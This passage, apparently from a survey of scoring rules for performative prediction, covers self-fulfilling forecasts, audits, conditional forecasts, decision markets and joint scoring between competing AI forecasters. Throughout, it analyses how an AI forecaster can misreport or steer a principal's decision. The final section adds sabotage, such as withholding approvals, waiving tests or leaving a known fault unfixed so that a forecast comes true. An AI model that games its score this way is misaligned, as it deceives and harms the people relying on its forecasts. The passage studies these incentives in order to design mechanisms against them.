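With three or more outcomes, even extreme stakes don't help. Suppose the release may ship on time, ship late or be cancelled. Honest forecasts that earn equal scores form curves. In the proof, the forecaster shifts its report along one of these curves, and people's reaction moves the true probabilities to where scores are higher. The designer cannot make every curve bend sharply enough to prevent this. As the forecast's effect on the outcome weakens, the smallest error the designer can guarantee shrinks no faster than that effect does.

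Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors get. For yes-or-no events, they made f a straight line with a slope between 0 and 1 and computed the report with the best Brier score. Up to a slope of 0.5, the largest errors were as large as the bound allows. Near that limit, the forecaster may gain little from a large error. If the fixed point is 51% and the slope is 0.5, the best report is 100%, which makes the true chance 75.5%. Reporting 100% instead of 51% lowers the expected loss only from 0.250 to 0.245. At steeper slopes the errors shrink, because almost any forecast comes close to fulfilling itself.

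They then drew 1,000 random linear reactions for events with five possible outcomes, and 948 runs finished within the two-minute limit. The average distance between the report and the truth was 0.10, which is roughly the result of overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. The paper describes errors greater than 5 to 10% as common in this setting. However, the setting is artificial, and many of the random reactions were strong. A forecast that few people read would cause much smaller errors.

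### Retraining without foresight

These errors arise because the forecaster considers the effect of its report when choosing what to report. Suppose instead that the newspaper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, counts the runs, and retrains its AI to match what happened. Each new forecast is f of the previous one. Starting from 50%, the forecasts go to 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and 36.7%, and eventually settle at 10%. They settle at 10% from any start below 60% and at 90% from any start above it.

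This happens because retraining takes the observed outcomes as given. The AI can reduce its loss by matching them more closely, but training does not reward it for having made them easier to predict. Retraining has nothing left to correct only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the process always converges if the strength of the effect is below 1. Otherwise, it may not converge. In the Covid example, a forecast of 80% leads to an intervention that lowers the chance to 25%. The next forecast is therefore 25%, which leads to no intervention and a chance of 80%, so the forecasts alternate forever.

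The same holds for an AI that learns in small steps, as long as each step adjusts the forecast while holding the outcome fixed. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson analysed it in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and the material later went into the joint paper. The guarantee no longer holds if the training method tries out different forecasts and reinforces those that scored well, as some kinds of reinforcement learning do. It can also fail if developers choose between learning algorithms by their total scores, because an algorithm that exploits its own influence will then score highest.

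Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecaster without foresight safer, since its reports are honest and it doesn't choose between fixed points in pursuit of a goal. But the fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts, and a newspaper that happens to start with a forecast of 70% will bring the chance of a bank run to 90%.

A fixed point also does not demonstrate foreknowledge. Suppose the bank would have had a 20% chance of a run if nobody had published a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 90% raises that chance to 90%. The forecast is honest, but it has added 70 percentage points to the risk, and it overstates the risk without a forecast by the same amount.

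### Auditing the forecaster

Investigating forecasters can discourage misreporting. If a financial institution misreports an important figure, for example, a court can demand its documents. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds to the score an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the true probability.

Let q be the probability of the event before anyone reads the forecast. In Chan's *drift* model, the forecast p pulls the probability towards itself, so that f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q. The expected audit penalty is (c/2)(p − q)², where c measures the severity. Provided that c is greater than 4α − 2, the best report under the Brier score is

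p = q + α(2q − 1)/(c + 2 − 4α),

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The release example has q = 0.7 and α = 0.2. Without an audit the formula gives 76.7%, as before. With c = 2 the best report falls to 72.5%, and with c = 10 to 70.7%. At c = 10 a ten-point misstatement costs 0.05 in expected penalties, about a quarter of the agent's whole Brier loss, and the agent still exaggerates a little.

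Chan proves that no finite penalty of this kind makes exact honesty the best policy under a strictly proper rule, unless q is 0%, 50% or 100%. Like the divergence, the penalty is flat at the truth, so a small exaggeration is barely penalised. Chan's solution is for the principal to pay the forecaster a fixed salary, whatever its accuracy, and rely on the audit alone. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable event, and it minimises the penalty by reporting q.

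A forecaster can honestly report either an event's chance if no forecast is published or its chance once the forecast is published. These differ in Chan's *reversion* model, where a very confident forecast pushes the event's probability back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. Suppose the candidate would have a 90% chance if nobody published a forecast. Under Chan's formula, a published forecast of 90% lowers the chance to about 64%, and the only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is about 78%. The audit compares the report with the probability before publication, so it penalises 78% and approves 90%. It therefore rewards foreknowledge of the default, even though the forecasts will look badly calibrated afterwards.

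Chan acknowledges that the penalty requires the auditor to know something about q, and that a wrong forecast may look as plausible as the right one. A principal who knew q would not need to ask the forecaster. An audit could still work if it relied on other evidence, such as internal calculations that disagree with the published number. Chan leaves open how to penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

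### Scoring the divergence alone

Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require the principal to know the true probability. Since the forecaster gains by lowering the entropy, the principal can remove the entropy from the score and penalize only the divergence, (p − f(p))². In the bank run, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% then have zero loss, and any other report has a positive loss. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if a correct forecast exists and the original rule is strictly proper, only correct forecasts minimize the divergence. In the Covid example no correct forecast exists, so the theorem doesn't apply unless the forecaster gives separate forecasts for intervening and not intervening.

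The principal cannot observe the divergence directly, because a single outcome doesn't show how likely it was. With at least two outcomes under the same forecast, she can estimate it. For a plain forecast p and n outcomes, let s be the share in which the event happened. The Brier version of the estimate is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The squared gap between s and p is too large on average, because s varies by chance even when the forecast is exactly right. The second term estimates the excess and removes it.

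Suppose the agent reports 70% for each of two similar releases. The table shows the estimate for each result and how likely that result is if the true chance is 70% or 50%.

| Result | Estimated divergence | Probability if the true chance is 70% | Probability if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ship | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| One ships | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Neither ships | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
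| Average estimate | | 0.00 | 0.04 |

If the forecast is right, the estimates average zero. If the true chance is 50%, they average 0.04, the square of the 20-point error. Two outcomes are therefore enough to give the right incentive to an agent that maximises its expected score, but individual estimates are very noisy. An agent whose forecast is exactly right still gets a loss of 0.49 in 9% of cases. Boeken presented the same theorem and estimator in the April 2026 talk, and said the method's drawback is that the divergence has to be estimated.

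Many important events do not repeat. The newspaper cannot repeat the same week with the same bank, and a second bank may have different depositors. The outcomes must also be independent. If two releases depend on the same server, and so both ship or neither does, s is always 0 or 1. The correction term is then zero, the estimate equals the ordinary Brier loss, and the agent again gains by making the releases more predictable.

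Removing the entropy causes another problem, even for forecasts that influence nobody. Under the ordinary Brier score, agent K from the earlier example did much better than an agent that always said 50%, because K could tell which releases were likely to ship. If the principal groups releases by the forecast they received, both agents have a divergence of zero, so K gets no credit for its knowledge. She could expose the uninformed agent by comparing only releases that really are alike, but she would need to know much of what K knows to identify them.

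## Forecasts that guide someone else's decision

A forecast can also change an event through the person who relies on it. If the manager sees a 40% chance of a release and lends the project two engineers, the chance may rise well above 40%.

She can avoid this by asking separately how likely the release is if she lends the engineers and how likely it is if she doesn't. A *conditional forecast* is a set of forecasts like these, one for each action someone might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

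In the Covid example, no single number could be correct, because every forecast led the officials to a decision that made it wrong. But a forecaster can report two numbers, a 25% chance of a large outbreak with an intervention and an 80% chance without one, and both are correct whatever the officials decide.

### When separate forecasts are enough

Conditioning on the reader's action removes the effect of the forecast being read only if the forecast makes no difference to the event once that action is known. Boeken and colleagues call this *forecast-invariance* and write it as P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), where Y is the event, A is the action and F is the forecast.

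Forecast-invariance fails if the forecast affects the event other than through the decision it guides. For example, if the developers also read the forecast and go home early when it looks good, the chance of a release with two extra engineers still depends on the forecast they saw.

It also fails, less obviously, if the manager knows something relevant that the forecaster doesn't. Suppose that half of all weeks are troubled and only the manager knows which ones. With extra engineers, the release ships in 80% of healthy weeks and 40% of troubled ones. If the forecast for working without help is low, she lends the engineers every week, and 60% of the releases with extra engineers ship. If it is high, she lends them only in troubled weeks, and 40% of those releases ship. The correct forecast for shipping with extra engineers therefore depends on what the forecaster told her about working without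 them. She can fix this by asking for separate forecasts for troubled and healthy weeks.

Boeken and colleagues prove that these conditions are exact, in the following sense. If the action separates the forecast from the event in a causal diagram, every mechanism that fits the diagram has exactly one correct conditional forecast. If it doesn't, some mechanism that fits the diagram has none. (A correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, but the diagram can't guarantee it.)

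The options also have to be specific. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecaster can predict a disappointing meal, which leads the diner to order something cheap, so the forecast again influences the outcome, this time through the choice of dish.

### Lies about the option that nobody tries

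Conditional forecasts create a new problem, because the manager sees only the result of the option she takes. The standard example, adapted here to the release, comes from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010). Suppose the release has a 50% chance of shipping under plan A and a 25% chance under plan B. The manager takes whichever plan has the higher forecast and scores the forecast for that plan.

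| Report for A | Report for B | Plan taken | Chance of shipping | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.19 | −0.56 |

The forecaster gains by understating how well plan A would do. The manager then takes plan B, which is worse for her but easier to predict. She finds that the forecast for plan B was accurate but never learns that the forecast for plan A was false. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast *observationally correct*, because it is correct for the option taken, but not *counterfactually correct*, which would require it to be correct for the other options.

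The forecaster can have an incentive to be dishonest when one plan is promising but uncertain and the other will predictably fail. It has no such incentive if the better plan is also the more predictable one. If plan A had a 95% chance of success, for example, an honest forecast would lead to both the better score and the better decision.

In Hudson's medical example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster that gives a single number scores best by reporting exactly 70%. The hospital then withholds extra care, 90% of these patients die, and the expected Brier loss is 0.13. If the hospital asks for conditional forecasts instead, the forecaster scores best by reporting 90% without extra care and something higher, say 95%, with it. Extra care then looks harmful,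 so the hospital withholds it, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. Honest forecasts would have led the hospital to give extra care, with an expected loss of 0.16. Conditional forecasts make the forecast for the chosen option accurate, but just as many patients die.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule avoids this if the principal always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "ships" and "slips" wouldn't change the score. The Brier and log scores are both symmetric. Symmetric rules are attractive because the principal doesn't have to tell anyone which outcomes she wants.

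Boeken and colleagues prove a more general result by dropping the assumption that the principal takes the option that looks best. Suppose the manager prefers plan A for other reasons and switches to plan B only if its forecast is at least 95%. The true chances are 50% for A and 90% for B. If the forecaster is honest, she takes plan A and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 95% for plan B, she takes plan B and the expected loss falls to 0.0925, so the forecaster does better by misreporting even the option she takes.

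The theorem applies to any ordinary scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can score higher than a perfect forecast of a hard one. No such rule guarantees correct forecasts for every way a principal might respond to them. Adding randomness to her decision is not enough by itself to change this.

### Choosing at random and reweighting the scores

Randomness does work if the manager also changes the score. In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the manager draw her plan from a lottery that gives every plan some chance but can strongly favour the one with the best forecast. She then divides the forecaster's score by the probability that the lottery gave to the chosen plan.

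If the lottery picks plan *a* with probability d, the forecaster receives 1/d times its score for that plan when it is picked. The factors d and 1/d cancel, so the forecaster's expected total is the sum of its expected scores for all the plans, as if the manager had tried every one. In the example, an honest forecaster expects −0.25 for plan A and −0.1875 for plan B, for a total of −0.4375. If it reports 20% for plan A instead, its expected total falls to −0.5275. Neither total depends on the lottery's odds, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them.

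Chen and colleagues prove that a payment formula can make forecasters strictly prefer honest reports only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose plan B has no chance, and two forecasters disagree only about what would happen under plan B. They agree about everything that can happen, so they expect the same payment for any given report, and no formula can make each of them strictly prefer its own honest report.

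Suppose the manager has a 50% forecast for some plan and pays $1,000 for each point by which a new forecast improves on its Brier score. A forecaster moves the number to 90%. If the lottery picks the plan, the Brier score improves by 0.24 if the release ships and worsens by 0.56 if the release slips.

| Plan's chance in the lottery | Score multiplied by | Payment if it ships | Payment if it slips |
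|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $480 | −$1,120 |
| 10% | 10 | $2,400 | −$5,600 |
| 1% | 100 | $24,000 | −$56,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $2,400,000 | −$5,600,000 |

If 90% is the true chance, the forecaster expects to earn $160 from this forecast in every row. But when the plan has only a 1% chance of being chosen, the forecaster has a 99% chance of earning nothing for it, a 0.9% chance of earning $24,000 and a 0.1% chance of owing $56,000. The theory assumes that forecasters don't mind such risks. As the plan's chance of being chosen approaches zero, the manager's possible loss grows without limit.

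Chen and colleagues show that the lottery must give each plan a chance at least as large as its biggest unweighted payment divided by the budget. With a budget of $10,000, a plan whose biggest unweighted payment is $240 needs a 2.4% chance. If there are ten such plans, the best can have at most a 78.4% chance, because the other nine need 21.6% between them. With 42 such plans, the minimum chances add up to more than 100%, so no lottery fits the budget. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that moves the risk from the market's creator to a third party. This spreads the cost of the rare large payments, but somebody still has to carry out a bad plan if the lottery picks it.

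The harder problem is that the decision maker must follow a random draw even when she dislikes the result. Chen and colleagues illustrate their market with a manager who wants to hire the faster of two software developers. She would have to risk hiring the slower one, which they admit is "simply not credible behavior". If the forecaster expects her to ignore an unwelcome draw, it again has an incentive to lie. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that an AI would need enormous amounts of training data to encounter options with tiny probabilities at all.

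The lottery suits cases where bad choices do little harm. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scores of this type to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a repeated choice. A simulation can try poor options freely, but a hospital can't withhold useful care from one patient in a hundred to give its forecaster an incentive to be honest.

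### Paying for results

Another approach is to give up symmetry and tell the forecaster what the principal wants. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies an expert who recommends an action and receives a share of the principal's gain from it. For example, if a firm promises a consultant 1% of the profit, he does best by recommending the most profitable plan.

A fixed share gets the manager an honest recommendation but no forecast. To learn what the expert expects, she can offer him shares at rising prices. He buys until the next share costs more than he thinks it will pay, so the number he buys reveals the value he expects. The simplest version of this has the formula

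score = m·y − m²/2,

where m is the value he reports and y is the value the manager actually gets. If he expects a value of μ, he does best to report m = μ, and his expected score is then μ²/2. For positive values this rises with μ, so he also wants her to take the best plan.

If a release is worth 1 when it ships and 0 when it slips, its expected value is the probability that it ships. Doubling the formula gives 2my − m², which equals the Brier score plus y. A manager who uses the Brier score can therefore fix the problem in the two-plan example by adding one point whenever the release ships. An honest forecaster then expects a score of −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, while one who lies to get plan B expects −0.1875 + 0.25 = 0.0625.

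Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, if the expert may hold any beliefs, a rule that secures honest recommendations can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the result, its expected value to the principal. Suppose the best plan leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes and another plan leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under the version of the Brier score they use, a perfect forecast scores 0.1 for the best plan and 1 for the bad one. Any reward for getting the ten probabilities right gives the expert an incentive to recommend plans whose results are easy to predict. The rule can strictly reward an honest probability for a yes-or-no event, but only because the event's expected value already determines its probability.

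Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a principal with several experts. When any expert might still overturn the others' advice, she must not let one of them profit from the project's failure, as a trader does by selling a company's shares short. She also cannot pay experts by how far they change her mind, which is how a prediction market rewards a trader who correctly moves a price from 50% to 10%. If two pieces of evidence imply the same value for the project, an expert whose evidence overturns the decision must receive the same expected payment as one whose evidence changes nothing. They suggest paying each expert according to how much access to his information was worth in advance.

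Hudson objects that it is often hard to specify what a principal wants, and that some outcomes might change her wishes or her ability to report them. The first part seems too strong, because the manager can wait and judge the outcome that occurs instead of assigning a value to every possible outcome beforehand. The second part is more serious, since an expert paid according to her verdict gains from anything that makes that verdict more favorable.

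The score also depends on more than accuracy, since two experts with equally accurate forecasts will earn different amounts if one advises on promising projects and the other on hopeless ones. If the expert can work on the project, he gains by making it succeed, so a high score is even weaker evidence of foreknowledge than a high Brier score.

### A small bonus for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues show that, when every result has a value between 0 and 1, a principal can reward accurate probabilities if she knows that the expected values of any two options differ by more than some amount Δ. She rewards the forecaster with the value she obtains plus a bonus, which is Δ times an ordinary proper score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bonus can never exceed Δ, so it can't make up for the expected value the forecaster loses by steering her to a worse option. Once she is taking the best option,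 only an honest forecast for that option maximizes the expected bonus.

Suppose the manager can choose between a large release and a small one. The large release has a 50% chance of shipping and is worth 1 if it does. The small release is certain to ship and is worth 0.45, so the large release has the higher expected value by 0.05. If the rescaled score is one minus the Brier loss, an honest forecast earns 0.75 on the large release and 1 on the small one.

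| Size of the bonus | Total for the large release | Total for the small release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.75 |

With a bonus of 0.04, the forecaster does best if the manager takes the large release, which is the right choice. With a bonus of 0.30, it does best if she takes the small one. The theorem guarantees a good choice for bonuses below the gap of 0.05, though in this example the choice goes wrong only above 0.20.

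This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer, who allow the expert to believe anything, including that two options are almost equally good. A principal rarely knows the gap between the options before hearing the forecast, though Boeken and colleagues suggest that she might for bold choices, such as a risky operation or marketing campaign. If she guesses the gap wrongly, the damage is limited because the forecaster never gains by making her decision worse by more than the bonus. A bonus of 0.04 therefore can't lead to a decision that is more than 0.04 worse than the best one.

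The incentive for accuracy is weak. With a bonus of 0.04, a forecaster who misstates the large release's chance by ten percentage points loses 0.04 × 0.01, or 0.0004, on a scale where the release itself is worth 1. An expert may not bother to get the probability right if doing so takes any effort. Forecasts for the options the decision-maker doesn't take also remain unchecked, although the forecaster has no reason to lie about them.

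### Experts with a stake in the decision

So far the forecaster has cared about the decision only because it affected the forecaster's payment. Many real advisers have interests of their own. A division of a company, for example, may exaggerate demand for a product to attract research money. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses the case of a mayor who must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a rented banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, about the chance of rain.

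Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, and the booking is worth 0.1 Brier points to the forecaster. The forecaster believes the chance is 30%. Reporting 41% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.11², or about 0.012 points, but gains it the 0.1 points from the booking, so the forecaster lies.

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the forecaster's stake in the decision from the payment. The mayor pays the Brier score, minus 0.1 points whenever she books the hall. The forecaster's total benefit from the payment and the booking is then just the Brier score, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal here is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal how she decides, as long as she promises to make the right deduction afterwards.

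An expert who benefits from the booking may refuse a contract that takes that benefit away. If the expert expects the mayor to book the hall anyway, the mayor may have to pay up to the benefit's full value to get a forecast at all. She would do better to consult someone who has little stake in the booking or whose interests resemble her own.

The mayor also needs to know the size of the expert's stake in her decision. Boutilier shows that if she knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Under the Brier score, a misreport lowers the expert's expected score by the square of its size, so the expert has no incentive to misreport by more than √(2δ). Even a range of 0.005 points allows an error of 10 percentage points. The incentive to misreport is greatest when the mayor is close to changing her mind, which is also when she has little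 to lose from the wrong choice.

Unlike the manager, Boutilier's mayor can always check the forecast, because she can see whether it rained no matter where she held the ceremony. The expert therefore can't lie undetected about an option just because nobody tried it. In the two-plan example, the forecaster's stake comes from the scoring rule itself, which gives 0.0625 more points for plan B than for plan A. The manager could in principle cancel this stake too, but to calculate it she would need to know the true chances under both plans, which is what she is asking the forecaster.

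### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson cancels the stake without knowing its size, by using a second forecaster. Each forecaster's score is its own proper score minus the average score of the others. For forecaster i among n forecasters, when the manager takes option *a*,

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ) − [the sum of s(pⱼ,ₐ) over the other forecasters] / (n − 1).

Here s is an ordinary rule such as the Brier score, and pᵢ,ₐ is forecaster i's forecast for option *a*. The scores always add up to zero. If the manager takes an easily predicted option, honest forecasters all score better under s by the same amount, and the subtraction removes the gain.

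The manager also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the manager believes the most favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two plans with true chances of 50% and 25%, both forecasters report 25% for plan B.

| Forecaster 1 on plan A | Forecaster 2 on plan A | Plan taken | Expected score of 1 | Expected score of 2 |
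|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one forecaster lies, the manager still takes plan A, and the liar loses 0.09 to its rival. If both lie, she takes plan B and both score zero. But this isn't stable, since either forecaster could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about plan A, which would lead her to adopt it.

Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. Suppose both forecasters report 60% for plan B, so the manager takes it. Either forecaster could lower its report to the true 25% and gain 0.35², or about 0.12, because the other's 60% would still keep plan B in first place.

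Hudson's proof generalises these two moves. In an *equilibrium*, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, every forecaster must expect a score of zero. With two forecasters, this is because either could guarantee itself zero by copying the other. If anyone has made a bad option look better than the best one, some forecaster can tell the truth about the bad option without changing the decision, and earn more than zero. If the forecasters have made the best option look worse than it is, one of them can tell the truth, get that option adopted and earn more than zero. So in every equilibrium the manager takes the option she would have taken with full information, and every forecast for that option is honest.

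The result doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem, which covers only a single forecaster. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that works for every consistent set of preferences the principal might have must subtract the average of the others' scores in this way. It can differ only by an extra term that the forecaster's own report can't affect. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build them in.

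Forecasts for the other options don't have to be exactly right, but competition between the forecasters limits the errors. If one forecaster is badly wrong about a rejected option, the other can describe it attractively enough to get it adopted and still win the comparison. A manager who wants strict honesty about more options can make her choice partly random. She can limit the random choice to options she would be willing to take, whereas Chen and colleagues' method gives every option some chance.

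The decision-maker may also have a very large number of options, because they must be specific to keep the forecasters from influencing her again. Hudson shows that she can divide the options in half, ask the forecasters what would happen if she chose from each half, keep the better half and repeat. This finds the best of 1,000 options in about ten rounds, and the forecasters still have an incentive to be honest.

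### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A separate network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences usually took the action that looked best, but had some chance of taking any of the others. Hudson trained the forecasting networks on the log score, using a method that accounted for how each forecast changed the principal's choice. This deliberately taught the networks to manipulate the principal when doing so raised their score.

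The first experiment compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In one, the network competed against an identical copy of its own forecast. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts, and trained each against the other.

Under ordinary training, the networks became the most accurate about whichever action the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the benefit to the principal stopped growing early. Hudson explains that once a network is wrong about an action, training rewards it for keeping the principal away from that action, and so does less to correct the error. With either form of competition, accuracy across all actions and the principal's benefit both kept rising.

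The second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two forms of competition with a third treatment, which stopped the training method from considering the principal's response. Competition between two different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the third treatment. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as the third treatment, unsurprisingly, since these two give the network almost the same corrections. The evidence that competition itself helps therefore comes mainly from the version with two different forecasts.

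The main results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, used the Brier score, or gave only actions of above-average appeal a chance of being chosen. But the experiments used tiny networks in an invented world, and Hudson calls for tests with real data. The networks also learned by gradual correction, so the results may not apply to a capable AI that works out which report will serve it best.

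### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than the other about some option, it gains when the manager takes that option. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 45% chance. Forecaster 1 knows both probabilities, but forecaster 2 knows only plan A's and thinks plan B has a 20% chance. If both report honestly, the manager takes plan A and both score zero. If forecaster 1 instead reports 51% for plan B, the manager takes plan B, which is the worse plan. Forecaster 1's report is then off by 6 percentage points and forecaster 2's by 25, so forecaster 1 expects to gain about 0.059.

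Hudson replies that the problem is smaller when both forecasts come from the same model, and that the networks in the experiments stayed honest even when their forecasts differed. This is somewhat reassuring about small random differences, but less relevant to two companies' systems with different data, where one system may always be better informed about a particular option.

Using one model for both forecasts makes collusion a greater concern, but the forecasters can't raise their combined score by conspiring because it is always zero. In an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) even finds a case where cooperation helps. The manager there averages three or more forecasts, so a single honest forecaster may be unable to shift the average enough to get the best option chosen. If groups can change their reports together, all the forecasters but one can do so and raise their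 own scores by lowering the remaining one's.

But the forecasters also lose nothing by lying together. In the last row of the table above, both report 20% for plan A and score zero, as they would if they were honest. If they prefer plan B for some other reason, such as an easier workload, their only incentive not to lie is the 0.09 that each could gain by abandoning the lie alone. Two copies of one model may reason alike, and each may correctly expect the other to keep lying.

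Training discourages such an arrangement because Hudson's method corrects each forecast while holding the other fixed, which rewards whichever forecaster departs from it. This protects the manager only if the model responds to that reward. The guarantee also assumes that the forecasters can affect the release only by influencing her choice, but a forecaster that can waive tests or withhold approvals has other ways to beat its rival.

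## Forecasters who can act on the event themselves

An agent that can merge code, waive tests and withhold approvals can change a release even if nobody reads its forecast. A proper scoring rule rewards such an agent for making the event easier to predict before it reports its forecast, and for making the outcome match the forecast afterwards.

### Before the report and after it

In the earlier example, an agent cut its expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.0475 by waiving tests to raise a release's chance of shipping from 50% to 95%. Withholding approvals to lower the chance to 5% would cut the loss by the same amount, so an agent that cares only about its score will do whichever is easier. In a software project that will often be sabotage, because many things have to go right for a release to ship and one missing approval can stop it. Sabotage also requires a smaller change when the release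 already looks doubtful. From 30%, the agent has to lower the chance by 25 points to reach 5%, but raise it by 65 points to reach 95%.

Once the agent has reported p, its score depends only on the outcome. The Brier score is −(1 − p)² if the release ships and −p² if it slips, so the agent gains

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

if the release ships rather than slips. Under the log score the gain is ln(p/(1 − p)). This difference is the agent's stake in the outcome.

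| Report | Stake under the Brier score | Stake under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.90 | −2.94 |
| 30% | −0.40 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 2.94 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

A negative stake means the agent scores better if the release slips. For example, an agent that has reported 30% improves its expected Brier score by 0.04 for every ten percentage points it takes off the chance of shipping. The Brier stake always lies between -1 and 1, but the log stake has no limit.

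The second temptation can arise even for an agent that had no plan to interfere. Suppose it honestly reports a 10% chance on Monday because of a fault that seems to need two weeks of work. On Wednesday it discovers a one-line repair that would raise the chance to 80%. The repair would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, so it now has a reason to leave the fault alone.

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, except possibly at one reported probability. A forecaster who believes a release has a 60% chance of shipping on time must prefer reporting 60% to reporting 50%, and one who believes 50% must prefer the opposite. The higher report must therefore score higher if the release ships and lower if it slips. The stake, which is the score if the release ships minus the score if it slips, thus rises with the report and can be zero for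 at most one reported probability. Removing the stake at every report would also remove the forecaster's incentive to report honestly.

### When predictable conduct is what the principal wants

Some principals are glad when a forecaster makes its own forecast come true. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) considers a company that pays people to photograph a place and asks each person the day before whether they will go in the daytime or at night. Electricity suppliers and shuttle bus operators have a similar interest in their customers' plans, because spare capacity costs money.

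In their example, a worker gives sun a 70% probability, cloud 20% and rain 10%. Apart from any payment, a daytime visit is worth 10 points to her in sun, 5 in cloud and 0 in rain. A night visit is worth 0, 5 and 8 respectively. The company adds a payment based on a strictly proper score with a maximum of α points.

If α is 5, her best plan is to go at night only if it rains, and she reports a 90% chance of a daytime visit. If α is 10, she reports 100% and goes in the daytime even if it rains. She loses 8 points on a rainy day, or 0.8 on average, but complete certainty raises her expected payment by about 0.94. She switches plans when α passes roughly 8.5.

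Oka and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, the worker's best forecast is honest and she has no reason to depart from it the next day. They also prove that no other kind of rule guarantees this. When they simulated weather the worker had not expected, larger payments made her more likely to stick to one of the actions she had said were possible. Larger payments also led her to name fewer possible actions.

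The worker never gives up more than α points of her own enjoyment to earn the payment, which suggests that a principal can limit steering by keeping the scores small. This protects the release less well, because the bound covers only the forecaster's own loss. The worker bears the loss herself when she stands in the rain, but an agent that waives a security test may lose nothing. Even a tiny reward could then be enough to make it waive the test, and the company's loss could be enormous.

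### Paying enough for the good outcome

Since a strictly proper rule has to give the agent a stake in the outcome, the principal might at least make sure the stake always favours the outcomes she wants. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worry in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that a prediction market on a terrorist attack may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release may encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it never gives forecasters an incentive to take actions that harm the principal, and characterise all proper scoring rules with this property.

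The simplest case is a yes-or-no event that the principal wants to happen. For example, a manager rewards the agent with its Brier score, plus a bonus of k points if a release ships. The bonus depends only on the outcome, so the agent's best report for any given chance of shipping is still that chance.

Multiplying the score by a factor that depends on the outcome would be unsafe. If the manager doubled the Brier score whenever the release shipped, an agent that believed the chance of shipping was 50% would do best to report 67%, because errors would be penalized twice as heavily if the release shipped. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that this can happen by accident. A forecaster who prefers earlier payment and is paid as soon as the outcome is known in effect puts more weight on the outcome that would be settled first, which is enough to make a strictly proper rule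 improper.

With the bonus, the agent's stake after reporting p is k + 2p − 1. If k is at least 1, this is never negative, so the agent never gains by delaying the release. If k is smaller, an agent that has reported less than (1 − k)/2 still gains when the release is delayed.

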